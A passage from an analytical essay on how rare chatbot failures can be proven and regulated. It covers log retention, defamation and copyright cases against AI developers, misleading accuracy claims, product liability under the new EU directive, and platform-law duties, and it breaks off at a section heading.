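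The provider would have to keep these records for longer than complaints take. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but most chatbots are not high-risk. Even six months can be too short. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint made to the Dutch authority in October 2023 about access to personal data held by OpenAI. The Irish commission took over the case and first wrote to OpenAI in September 2024. If the complaint had instead concerned a harmful answer, a log kept for six months would have been deleted before the commission asked for it.

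Storing conversations for longer is hard to reconcile with privacy, because the provider would be keeping millions of people's medical questions and confessions in case a few of them complain. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies should keep data only as long as they need it. Stored conversations can also end up in other people's lawsuits. Futurism reports that a court gave the New York Times access to ChatGPT logs that included chats users had deleted.

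As a compromise, the provider could keep full records for a short time and preserve them as soon as someone complains to it. In the Irish case, the person wrote to OpenAI in June 2023, 15 months before the regulator did. For older conversations, the provider could keep only the model version and a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if a single character changes. A user who saved the conversation could then prove that it was genuine without the provider having to store the text. This would not help people whom a chatbot defames in a stranger's conversation, because they have no copy to show.

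### False statements about Holmen and Walters

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It answered that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority. Its *Complaint* (2025) quotes the question and the answer and links to the saved conversation, but doesn't say how many times he asked.

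Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that a journalist sent ChatGPT the same question, got a neutral answer, and concluded that OpenAI had changed the system. One retest can't show that, because even if ChatGPT told the murder story in half of its answers, a single retry would miss it half the time. OpenAI had in fact made a change. Noyb notes that it had since released a model that searches the web, which might make the story less likely to recur. The saved conversation is direct evidence of what Holmen saw, and the retest is almost no evidence about it.

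The complaint relies on the duty in EU data protection law to keep personal data accurate. It asks the authority to fine OpenAI and to order the company to delete the answer and retrain the model until its results about Holmen are accurate. Even after 2,995 accurate answers to Holmen's question, the authority could be only 95% confident that the probability of a false answer was below 1 in 1,000 per prompt, and only for that wording. OpenAI might prefer a block to retraining. heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that, in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data. A block would prevent false answers about Holmen from reaching anyone who asks that question, but it would also stop testers from finding out whether the underlying model had improved. The Irish commission has since taken over the case, and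 noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

A court in the US state of Georgia reached a decision in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link to the document. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that after "repeated attempts" it described a case of embezzlement and named the radio host Mark Walters as the accused. Riehl found within an hour and a half that this was wrong. Nobody had to reproduce the answer, because OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) called the information "obviously erroneous".

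OpenAI argued that AI output is probabilistic by nature, that responsible users check it, and that a warning about inaccurate information appeared under the text box. The court ruled for the company in May 2025 on three grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. According to the ABA Journal, the judge also found neither negligence nor actual malice and held that Walters could not recover damages.

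The first ground depends on what Riehl knew, not on the model's failure rate. His repeated attempts mattered because the earlier replies had shown him that ChatGPT could not read the document. A landlord who asked once about a prospective tenant, and had no other source, might reasonably believe the same accusation. The ruling therefore protects providers less than a rule that nobody may rely on a probabilistic answer.

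### Song lyrics from simple prompts

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The prompts were as simple as "What is the refrain of [song title]", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that the texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It ruled that both storing the lyrics in the model and delivering them to users counted as copying (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

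The number of attempts hardly matters to the finding that the model had memorised the songs. Suppose a model that had never seen a song had a one in ten chance of guessing each next word. It would get 30 words in a row right once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a billion attempts would not make a chance match plausible. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court accepted prompting as a way to find out whether a model contains a work. The number of attempts would still matter for estimating how many users had received the lyrics.

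The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs, partly because the prompts were so simple, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the models, and a user who only asks for a refrain contributes little to the result. A user who had pasted in half the song and asked for the rest would have contributed more.

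In July 2026, while OpenAI's appeal was still open, the same court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno in a case about six songs (*KI-Urteil* (2026)). That judgment is not final either. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the EU's top court suggested, in a non-binding opinion, that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles.

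### Watermarks that real users saw

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, because some generated images bore versions of Getty's watermarks. Part of the case depended on whether real users had received such images. According to the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the parties agreed that, for each version of the model, Getty had to prove that at least one output in the UK carried a Getty watermark and at least one carried a watermark from its iStock brand. Stability did not argue that a handful of cases would be too trivial to count.

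Getty's team produced watermarks with several kinds of prompt, and the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, asked which of those prompts real users would write.

| Getty's prompts | Finding about real use |
|---|---|
| Captions copied from Getty's websites | No evidence that users of Stable Diffusion did this |
| Captions reworded by ChatGPT | No evidence |
| New prompts in the style of Getty's captions | No evidence |
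| Short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art" | Representative of real use |

To test whether users copied captions, the parties examined 10,000 real prompts from three days in 2025. Only one prompt shared five or more consecutive words with a Getty caption, and it was "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. On Getty's own image generator, at least 15 prompts in 10,000 matched captions. By contrast, the words "vector art" appeared in prompts that users had posted online with the watermarked results. One user reported a prompt that produced an iStock watermark in well over half of images. Anyone with that prompt and the same version of the model could have checked the complaint in a few minutes.

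Stability ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions of the model, with 4,000 image requests for each version, and found no watermarks. The judge nevertheless found that real users in the UK had probably received them from two of those versions. Both findings can be true because a result of zero in 4,000, even if all the images were independent, would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,300 with 95% confidence. By one estimate, users made 690 million images through Stability's official channels in a little over a year. At that rate, about half a million of them would have had watermarks.

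Getty tried 2,600 times to produce watermarks with the two newest versions, using prompts designed for that purpose, and never succeeded. Its other experiments produced four watermarked images, but with prompts that the judge considered unrealistic or that fell outside the case. She found no evidence that any real user had received a watermark from these versions, and she rejected that part of the claim. The 2,600 clean images don't prove that no user ever did, because a rate of one watermark per 10 million images would still produce about 70 in 690 million. But Getty had the burden of proof, and Stability had evidence that it had removed watermarked pictures from the training data. Getty argued that users throw away spoilt images without telling anyone. The judge largely accepted that people behave this way, but Getty still needed evidence that a watermark had appeared.

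Stability held better evidence, the 243 million images that users had made through one of its services. Its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be very expensive, and Getty dropped its request for them. The judge held that Getty could have analysed or sampled the images and could not complain about the consequences of not doing so. If one image in 10,000 had a watermark, a random sample of 30,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. The experts agreed that neither side's experiments established how likely watermarks were, and the judge made no finding on this.

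Getty also dropped a claim about outputs that copied its photographs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The block gave Getty most of what it wanted from that claim, but it also prevented anyone from repeating the test on the same service. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge found some trade mark infringement by the older versions of the model and refused Stability permission to appeal that finding. She allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model itself is an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says the Court of Appeal hearing is scheduled for November 2026.

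### Tens of thousands of attempts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J of its complaint contains 100 examples of the model behind ChatGPT reproducing passages from Times articles. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and accused the newspaper of picking its examples from many attempts. In a court filing the following month, OpenAI said the Times had made "tens of thousands of attempts" (Carrier Management (2024)). The filing also said that the Times had to feed the model parts of the articles it wanted reproduced, according to The Decoder's *The New York Times allegedly paid someone to hack OpenAI's models*.

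These are two separate objections. If the Times got 100 copied passages from 50,000 attempts, it succeeded once in every 500. At that rate, copying would not be rare on a service with hundreds of millions of users if they wrote similar prompts. The objection about pasted text is stronger, because few users are likely to write such prompts. The examples can still show that the model memorised the articles, as GEMA's prompts did for lyrics, but not how many readers used ChatGPT instead of paying for the newspaper.

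A court needs the failed attempts as well as the successful ones to assess either objection, because it cannot calculate a success rate without both. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to order the Times to hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and to let OpenAI question the consultant who worked on them. The Times's lawyers may see this request as an attack on their preparation of the case.

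The Times, in turn, wanted records of the answers ordinary users had received. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the newspapers and hand over only those (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Such a search could miss an answer that copies an article without naming its source. It would also leave out the harmless conversations, which the parties need to calculate how often copying occurs.

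OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. Taken literally, that leaves 0.01%, or 2,000 relevant conversations in the sample. The magistrate judge noted that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of logs, and 0.01% of 20 billion would be 2 million. If the 20 million logs are a random sample and contain no copied articles, the upper bound on the rate of copying would be about one in 6.7 million conversations, far lower than any experiment with prompts could establish.

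Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the magistrate judge also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against copying. Logs from after OpenAI installed the filter would show how well it works but would understate how often users had received copied text before. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that the court dismissed some claims in August 2026. The case is still pending.

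### When one output is enough

Some harms are complete after a single chatbot output. A false accusation of murder does damage once someone reads and believes it, even if the model never repeats it. The same is true of a copied song or false information that a customer relies on. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot told one customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Moffatt did not have to show that the chatbot had misled anyone else.

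For such harms, a failure rate matters mainly for deciding what the provider should have known and what it must now change. A reliable record of the single output proves that the event happened, but not that it was unlawful. Walters, for example, lost his defamation suit against OpenAI over a recorded false statement by ChatGPT.

Other harms exist only as a pattern across many answers. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what salary to request and suspects that it would have told a man to ask for more. The answer she got can't show this on its own, even if the provider confirms every word, because a man might have received the same figure. Testers would have to send the question many times, changing only the sex of the person asking, and compare the answers. Her complaint is a good reason to run that test, even if nobody can reproduce the exact answer she got.

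One watermarked image was legally enough for Getty's claim, but Getty had to prove that the image came from realistic use. A regulator could avoid much of the argument about proof by stating in advance whether a complainant must show that the model can produce an output, that a real user received it, or that users receive it often.

### Rules for handling complaints

The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but it sets no test for complaints about an answer that does not recur. The simplest rule, dismissing a complaint whenever an investigator cannot reproduce the answer, would reject nearly every true complaint about a rare failure. It would also reward a provider for changing its model quickly after a complaint, whether or not the change fixed anything. The rule would, however, cost little to apply and would stop people who forge screenshots.

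It would work better to require the provider, once someone reports a harmful answer, to preserve the conversation, the model version and the other settings until the case ends. If the provider deleted them after the report, the authority could presume that the complainant's account was correct. The EU's new Product Liability Directive already uses disclosure orders and presumptions in claims for damages. The presumption should not apply to records that a provider deleted on schedule before anyone complained, or providers would have a reason to keep every conversation indefinitely.

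Retests are still useful for deciding what to do first. An investigator could send the exact input 300 times under the original settings, which costs little and has a 95% chance of revealing a harmful answer that occurs in at least 1% of attempts. If the harmful answer appears, the provider should repair the fault at once. If it doesn't, the complaint should stay open while the authority looks for similar ones. The investigator should set the number of attempts in advance and publish it with the result, as with tests before approval.

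Organisations that test chatbots in order to complain about them should also report all their attempts. Ordinary users rarely count theirs, so requiring them to do so would exclude many honest people.

Several independent complaints can be convincing even if no retest reproduces the reported answer. Suppose an authority judges that a chatbot that sometimes gives the answer is five times as likely to prompt a detailed complaint as one that never does. Four such complaints from unconnected people have a combined likelihood ratio of 5⁴, or 625. The calculation is not valid if the complainants read about the answer in the same newspaper, so the authority should check when each first reported it. Platform law's procedures for reporting and removing content are of limited help because they usually assume that the offending item is still online to inspect.

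## Error rates in consumer protection and product liability

A user who can prove what a chatbot told them still needs a law that makes the provider responsible for it. Under consumer protection law, regulators can act against deception, which depends on what a company claimed about its product, or unfairness, which depends on the injury its conduct causes. Injured people can also sue for compensation under product liability law if the product was defective.

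### An advertised rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These two limits are equal. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in a model's output.

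Texas investigated Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. A press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the figures "likely inaccurate" but gave no measured rate to replace them. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* notes that Texas brought the case even though Pieces sold to hospitals, not consumers.

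To show with 95% confidence that its rate of severe hallucinations is below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would need about 300,000 consecutive summaries without one, according to the zero-failure formula. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so the obstacle was the time needed to check them. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* describes a study in which a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 255 clinicians. Checking only for severe errors would be quicker, but even at five minutes per summary it would take 25,000 hours.

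A year earlier, Pieces Technologies (2023) had claimed a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. That limit is 100 times higher than the later one, and supporting it would take only 2,995 summaries with no severe hallucinations. The same press release also writes the rate as "<.001", which would become the later claim if a percent sign were added. There is no public evidence that the later figure arose this way, and the company's chief executive said the rate was improving rapidly. Across 5.4 million summaries, there could be up to 54 severe hallucinations under the later claim and up to 5,400 under the earlier one.

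Refuting such a claim takes much less work than supporting it. If the true rate were 0.1%, an investigator who checked 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe hallucination. If the product met the advertised rate, the chance would be only 3%.

The advertised phrase "per 100,000" also lacks a unit. If the unit were statements and each summary contained 20, the rate could be as high as 1 in 5,000 summaries. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces to explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, and bars it from making unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and give them what they need to watch for patterns of error. These duties last five years.

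### Evidence before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive practices, had an easier case against Workado, a company selling a program that was supposed to tell AI-written text from human writing with more than 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the program was about 53% accurate on non-academic text in testing. Twenty texts would have been enough to reveal this gap. A detector with 53% accuracy gets about nine of them wrong, while one with 98% accuracy would get nine or more wrong less than once in 10 billion such tests.

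The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing text. A good score on academic writing would therefore not have supported Workado's accuracy claim.

The complaint also treated the lack of evidence as a separate violation. Advertisers must have adequate support for a claim when they make it, so the FTC can win without establishing the true figure. This matters for rare failures because proving the true rate might require a regulator to check hundreds of thousands of outputs itself.

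The order, which the FTC later made final, requires evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" but does not specify a sample size. For a claimed failure rate, the natural reading is that the upper confidence bound should lie below the advertised rate. The test should also use realistic inputs and the version of the model now on sale.

Under deception law, a provider that publishes a failure rate takes a legal risk that a competitor avoids by publishing none, even if the competitor's product is worse. Regulators need another legal basis for acting against providers that don't publish.

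### When an injury is unfair

The FTC set out its test for unfairness in a policy statement in 1980. An injury to consumers makes a practice unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It is substantial.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.
- Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

Congress wrote this test into law in 1994. According to a later FTC history, the agency had misused its power in the 1970s by acting against whatever it saw as contrary to public policy, and requiring it to weigh costs and benefits was meant to restrain it.

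The statement excludes trivial and speculative harms, and usually emotional ones. A footnote adds that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people" or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm". A chatbot that misstated a bank's fees and cost 5 million customers $2 each would fit the first description. The second best fits a rare but grave error, though "significant" is open to interpretation. In the earlier example of one dangerous dose per million outputs, an average user's yearly risk of poisoning was about 1 in 38,000, which means thousands of poisonings a year among several hundred million users. The footnote does not specify whether significance depends on each person's risk or the total harm.

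The benefits a regulator weighs depend on how it defines the practice. If the practice is offering a medical chatbot, millions of useful answers count in its favour, and a rare error will seldom outweigh them. If the practice is leaving out a filter that blocks dangerous doses, the only benefits are the money the provider saved and the correct answers the filter would have blocked by mistake. The narrower definition is more useful because the regulator usually wants the provider to add the filter, not remove the chatbot.

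The FTC took the narrower approach in its 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. In one five-day period, a single photograph triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, according to the FTC's business guidance on the case.

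The FTC based its case on what Rite Aid had failed to do, so it did not have to name a tolerable rate of false matches. The company had not tested the system or asked its suppliers for test results, although one supplier had disclaimed all responsibility for accuracy. Rite Aid also used blurry photographs and did not track false matches. Customers could hardly avoid the system because the company kept it secret from them. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Before it uses any automated biometric security system in the future, it must have proof that the system is accurate, and it must shut the system down if errors put customers at risk.

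Rite Aid settled, so no court tested this reasoning. Its errors were also frequent enough for staff to notice, and it is uncertain whether a failure rate of one in a million would lead to the same result. The duty to measure still carries over well to chatbots. A provider that has never sampled its chatbot's answers about medicines cannot credibly argue that it could not have known about the dangerous ones.

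### Whether a general warning is enough

Providers often rely on a one-line notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. AGCM (2025), Italy's competition and consumer authority, examined such a notice in a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The notice described answers as AI-generated and "for reference only", and it appeared in English even when users wrote in Italian. AGCM objected that this did not adequately inform users about hallucinations. DeepSeek replied that no provider has found a way to eliminate them.

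AGCM closed the case in December 2025 without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek made several promises. The company agreed to display a permanent banner in Italian, which GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* translates in part as "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies". It also agreed to add a further notice to answers on medical, legal and financial subjects, translate its terms of use, and reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to current sources. If it breaks these promises, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) reports similar outcomes for the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI.

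AGCM considered the notices sufficient on their own and welcomed the technical work as an extra. The promise to reduce hallucinations has no target, so cutting the rate from 1 in 100 answers to 1 in 101 would arguably satisfy it.

The new banner is clearly better than the old one because people who might mistake a chatbot for an encyclopedia will see that they should check its answers. That is a sensible remedy for frequent, minor mistakes, but it does much less about rare, grave ones. The same words appear under every answer, so users can't tell from them which answer is wrong. If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 50,000 answers and users take five minutes to check each answer, they will spend more than 4,000 hours in total to catch one error. Most people will stop checking long before then, and their experience will seem to justify stopping.

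A specific instruction could work better than a general warning. Beside every dose, the provider could tell the reader to check it against the leaflet in the packet. That instruction would apply to far fewer answers and take seconds to follow. Better still, the provider could make the comparison automatically before sending the answer. A general warning may show that a provider did not deceive anyone, but it is weak evidence that users could reasonably have avoided an injury.

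### A random bad answer as a defect

Product liability law favors the injured person. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers 10 million questions about medicines a year, and one answer in 50,000 recommends a dangerous dose. If one in 50 of those 200 dangerous answers leads to an injury, the chatbot injures four people a year.

Apart from inadequate warnings, American law distinguishes two main kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a single item, such as a kettle that leaves the factory with a cracked handle. The maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect affects every item made to the same plan. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

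A claimant could argue that the dangerous answer is a manufacturing defect. The company meant its chatbot to give the correct dose and usually succeeded, so this answer departs from the intended design, as the cracked kettle does. Bottling companies cannot escape liability for an exploding bottle by showing that millions of others were sound. They know roughly how many will fail, and they can insure against the claims and include the cost in the price.

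The company could reply that it sold a single system, not a series of separate answers. Every user gets the same model, with its weights exactly as the engineers left them. The model also chooses each word at random by design, so a dangerous answer once in 50,000 times is how the product works. On this view, the claimant must identify a better design, such as one with a filter that compares each dose with an official maximum. If each year the filter cost $100,000 and prevented two injuries worth $100,000 each, the company would struggle to defend leaving it out. If nobody could build a filter that worked, the claim would fail.

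The manufacturing view fits chatbot B because its failures are random, while the design view fits chatbot A because it always fails on the same misspelling. The choice of view matters most when a provider has already taken every reasonable precaution, because the four injured people would then receive compensation under the manufacturing view but not under the design view.

A provider may also deny that the answer is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. The court held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims against the companion service Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas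 its characters expressed. An answer that recommends a dangerous dose is hard to classify under these rulings, because the harm comes from the words but the company's software produced them.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* replaces a 1985 product liability law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

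The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a maker is liable even without fault, and that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a maker. The maker can also be liable for faulty updates while it controls the software. Unlike the AI Act's main duties, these rules do not depend on whether a system is high-risk, so they also cover a general chatbot that gives bad advice about painkillers.

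A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, how the maker presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it keeps learning after sale and whether its users have special needs. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The preamble adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

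The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes further presumptions:

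| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

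Compensation under the directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. It does not cover purely financial loss, such as when a customer's AI agent makes a bad investment, and someone defamed by a chatbot cannot use it either. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped some of these people to prove fault, but the Commission withdrew its proposal. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

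### One wrong answer in 50,000

Suppose one of the four people injured by the medicines chatbot lives in a country that has adopted the directive. She saved the conversation, in which she asked how many tablets she could take in a day and the chatbot gave double the safe number. She followed the advice and damaged her liver.

The directive covers her kind of injury, but the company may argue that her complaint is about information. In 2021, the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the printed newspaper was not defective, because the advice was separate from the physical product. The new directive also excludes pure information from its definition of a product. Her best reply is that the chatbot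 is itself a product whose function is to work out answers, and that it performed this function dangerously. This seems the better reading, since liability for medical software would otherwise mean little, but no court has decided the point under the directive.

The parties would next dispute whether the chatbot was defective. The company would argue that 49,999 of every 50,000 answers are safe and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection. The claimant would answer that people who buy a chatbot for advice about medicines should be able to expect advice that won't poison them. An English court accepted a similar argument in 2001, in a case about patients who caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the virus, and for some of the period they had no test for it. The judge held that the infected bags were defective anyway, because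 the public had not accepted that risk and was entitled to expect clean blood. Later English judges have been more willing to consider whether a maker could have avoided the danger, so the claimant's argument is credible but might fail.

The low failure rate would matter less for proof than the company might hope. Asking the chatbot again would almost certainly produce a safe answer, but the saved conversation should make her claim plausible enough for a disclosure order. The court could then order the company to disclose its own log, the model version and its test results. If the company withheld them, the court would presume a defect. A court might also treat an answer giving double the safe dose as an obvious malfunction. The causal link should be easier to establish because overdoses typically damage the liver. The company could still contest it by showing, for example, that she was already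 ill when she asked.

The company could try the defence that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but a provider that has measured a failure rate of 1 in 50,000 would struggle to argue this. A court could still reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, for instance because she ignored a clear instruction to check the leaflet. A specific warning would therefore give the company some protection.

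### Whether liability punishes the safer system

The main objection to this outcome is that it could drive out systems that are safer than their alternatives. Suppose patients could instead ring a helpline staffed by nurses, who gave a dangerous answer once in 5,000 calls. For the same 10 million questions, the helpline would injure 40 people a year and the chatbot four. But the helpline provides a service, and people injured by a service must usually prove negligence. If only one in ten succeeded, the helpline would pay for four injuries, as many as the chatbot's provider. At €100,000 per injury, each would pay €400,000 a year, or 4 cents per answer, although the helpline injured ten times as many people. If the cost persuaded the provider to withdraw the chatbot and its users rang the helpline, 36 more people would be injured each year.

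European politicians disagree about how seriously to take this worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." That is a fair reply to anyone who wants an exemption merely because a product is new, but it doesn't address the worry. People can replace a dangerous charger with a safe one, but if they give up the chatbot, they may turn to a worse source of advice.

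A stronger reply is that compensation and permission to sell are separate questions. A regulator can decide that the chatbot should stay on sale because it prevents more injuries than it causes, and a court can still order the provider to pay the four people the chatbot injures. It would be odd to make those four bear all the losses from a product that benefits its other users. Liability also gives the provider a reason to make the chatbot safer. A filter that halved injuries would save the provider €200,000 a year, so installing one would be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

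This reply works if the provider can recover 4 cents per answer from its customers. The provider of a free chatbot may not be able to, and it earns nothing for the injuries the chatbot prevents. It might then have the chatbot refuse every question about medicines, leaving people to guess. The unequal treatment of the chatbot and the helpline makes refusal more likely, and the fairest correction would be to make it easier for people harmed by the helpline to get compensation too.

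The United States faced a similar problem with vaccines in the 1980s, when lawsuits led several manufacturers to stop making them. In 1986, Congress created a programme that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove fault. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents, funds the programme. Regulators decide separately which vaccines may be sold. A comparable fund could keep a useful chatbot available and still pay the people it injures. But a flat levy would weaken each provider's reason to reduce its own errors, so the levy should rise with the failure rate measured in an independent sample of the chatbot's answers.

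## Single outputs and systemic failure in platform law

Liability law determines who pays for one injury, whereas platform law deals with services that carry millions of posts a day, where some illegal posts will always get through. Legislators have therefore had to decide whether a company breaks the law each time it leaves an illegal post up, or only when it handles such posts badly in general. Most laws combine the two approaches, with some duties covering individual posts that somebody has reported and others covering the service as a whole.

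### Germany's fines for systemic failings

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove an obviously illegal post and usually seven days to remove any other illegal one. Companies faced fines of up to €50 million. But the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, reserved fines over removals for systemic failings, so a network that misjudged one post did not normally have to pay.

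In April 2023 the office opened proceedings against Twitter, now X, over reported posts that had stayed up too long. The posts had appeared over about four months, and all insulted the same person in similar ways. The office treated this pattern as a sign of a systemic failing. A cluster of similar cases can reveal a faulty procedure even when the overall failure rate is low, so the office did not need to know what share of all complaints Twitter mishandled.

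In an earlier case, the office fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for publishing a report that left out many of the complaints it had received. Germany repealed most of the NetzDG in May 2024, after the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced it.

### What the Digital Services Act counts

Article 16 of the DSA requires every hosting service, meaning one that stores content for its users, to let anyone report an individual item as illegal. The notice should explain why the item is illegal and give its exact location, usually a web address. If the illegality is plain from the notice and the provider leaves the item up, it can lose its protection from liability for that item, even if it rarely fails elsewhere on the service.

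Article 15 requires all but the smallest providers to report on their moderation at least once a year. Those that use automated tools must also publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. The article sets no maximum error rate, and the published rate depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a filter removes a million posts, 20,000 users appeal, and the platform restores 5,000 posts. The error rate is 0.5% if calculated as a share of removals and 25% if calculated as a share of appeals. Neither figure includes illegal posts that the filter missed, which the platform could estimate only by sampling the posts it left up.

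Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, these services must assess the systemic risks that arise from their design or use. They must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against it. The DSA doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

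*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) shows how the European Commission applies these duties. It concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, millions of which received billions of views in the EU. The Commission objected that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of the risk, had not adapted its tools to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk, and had let the problem continue largely unchanged through four annual reports. It did not compare the number of advertisements or views with a permitted rate. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

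### Choosing which errors to make

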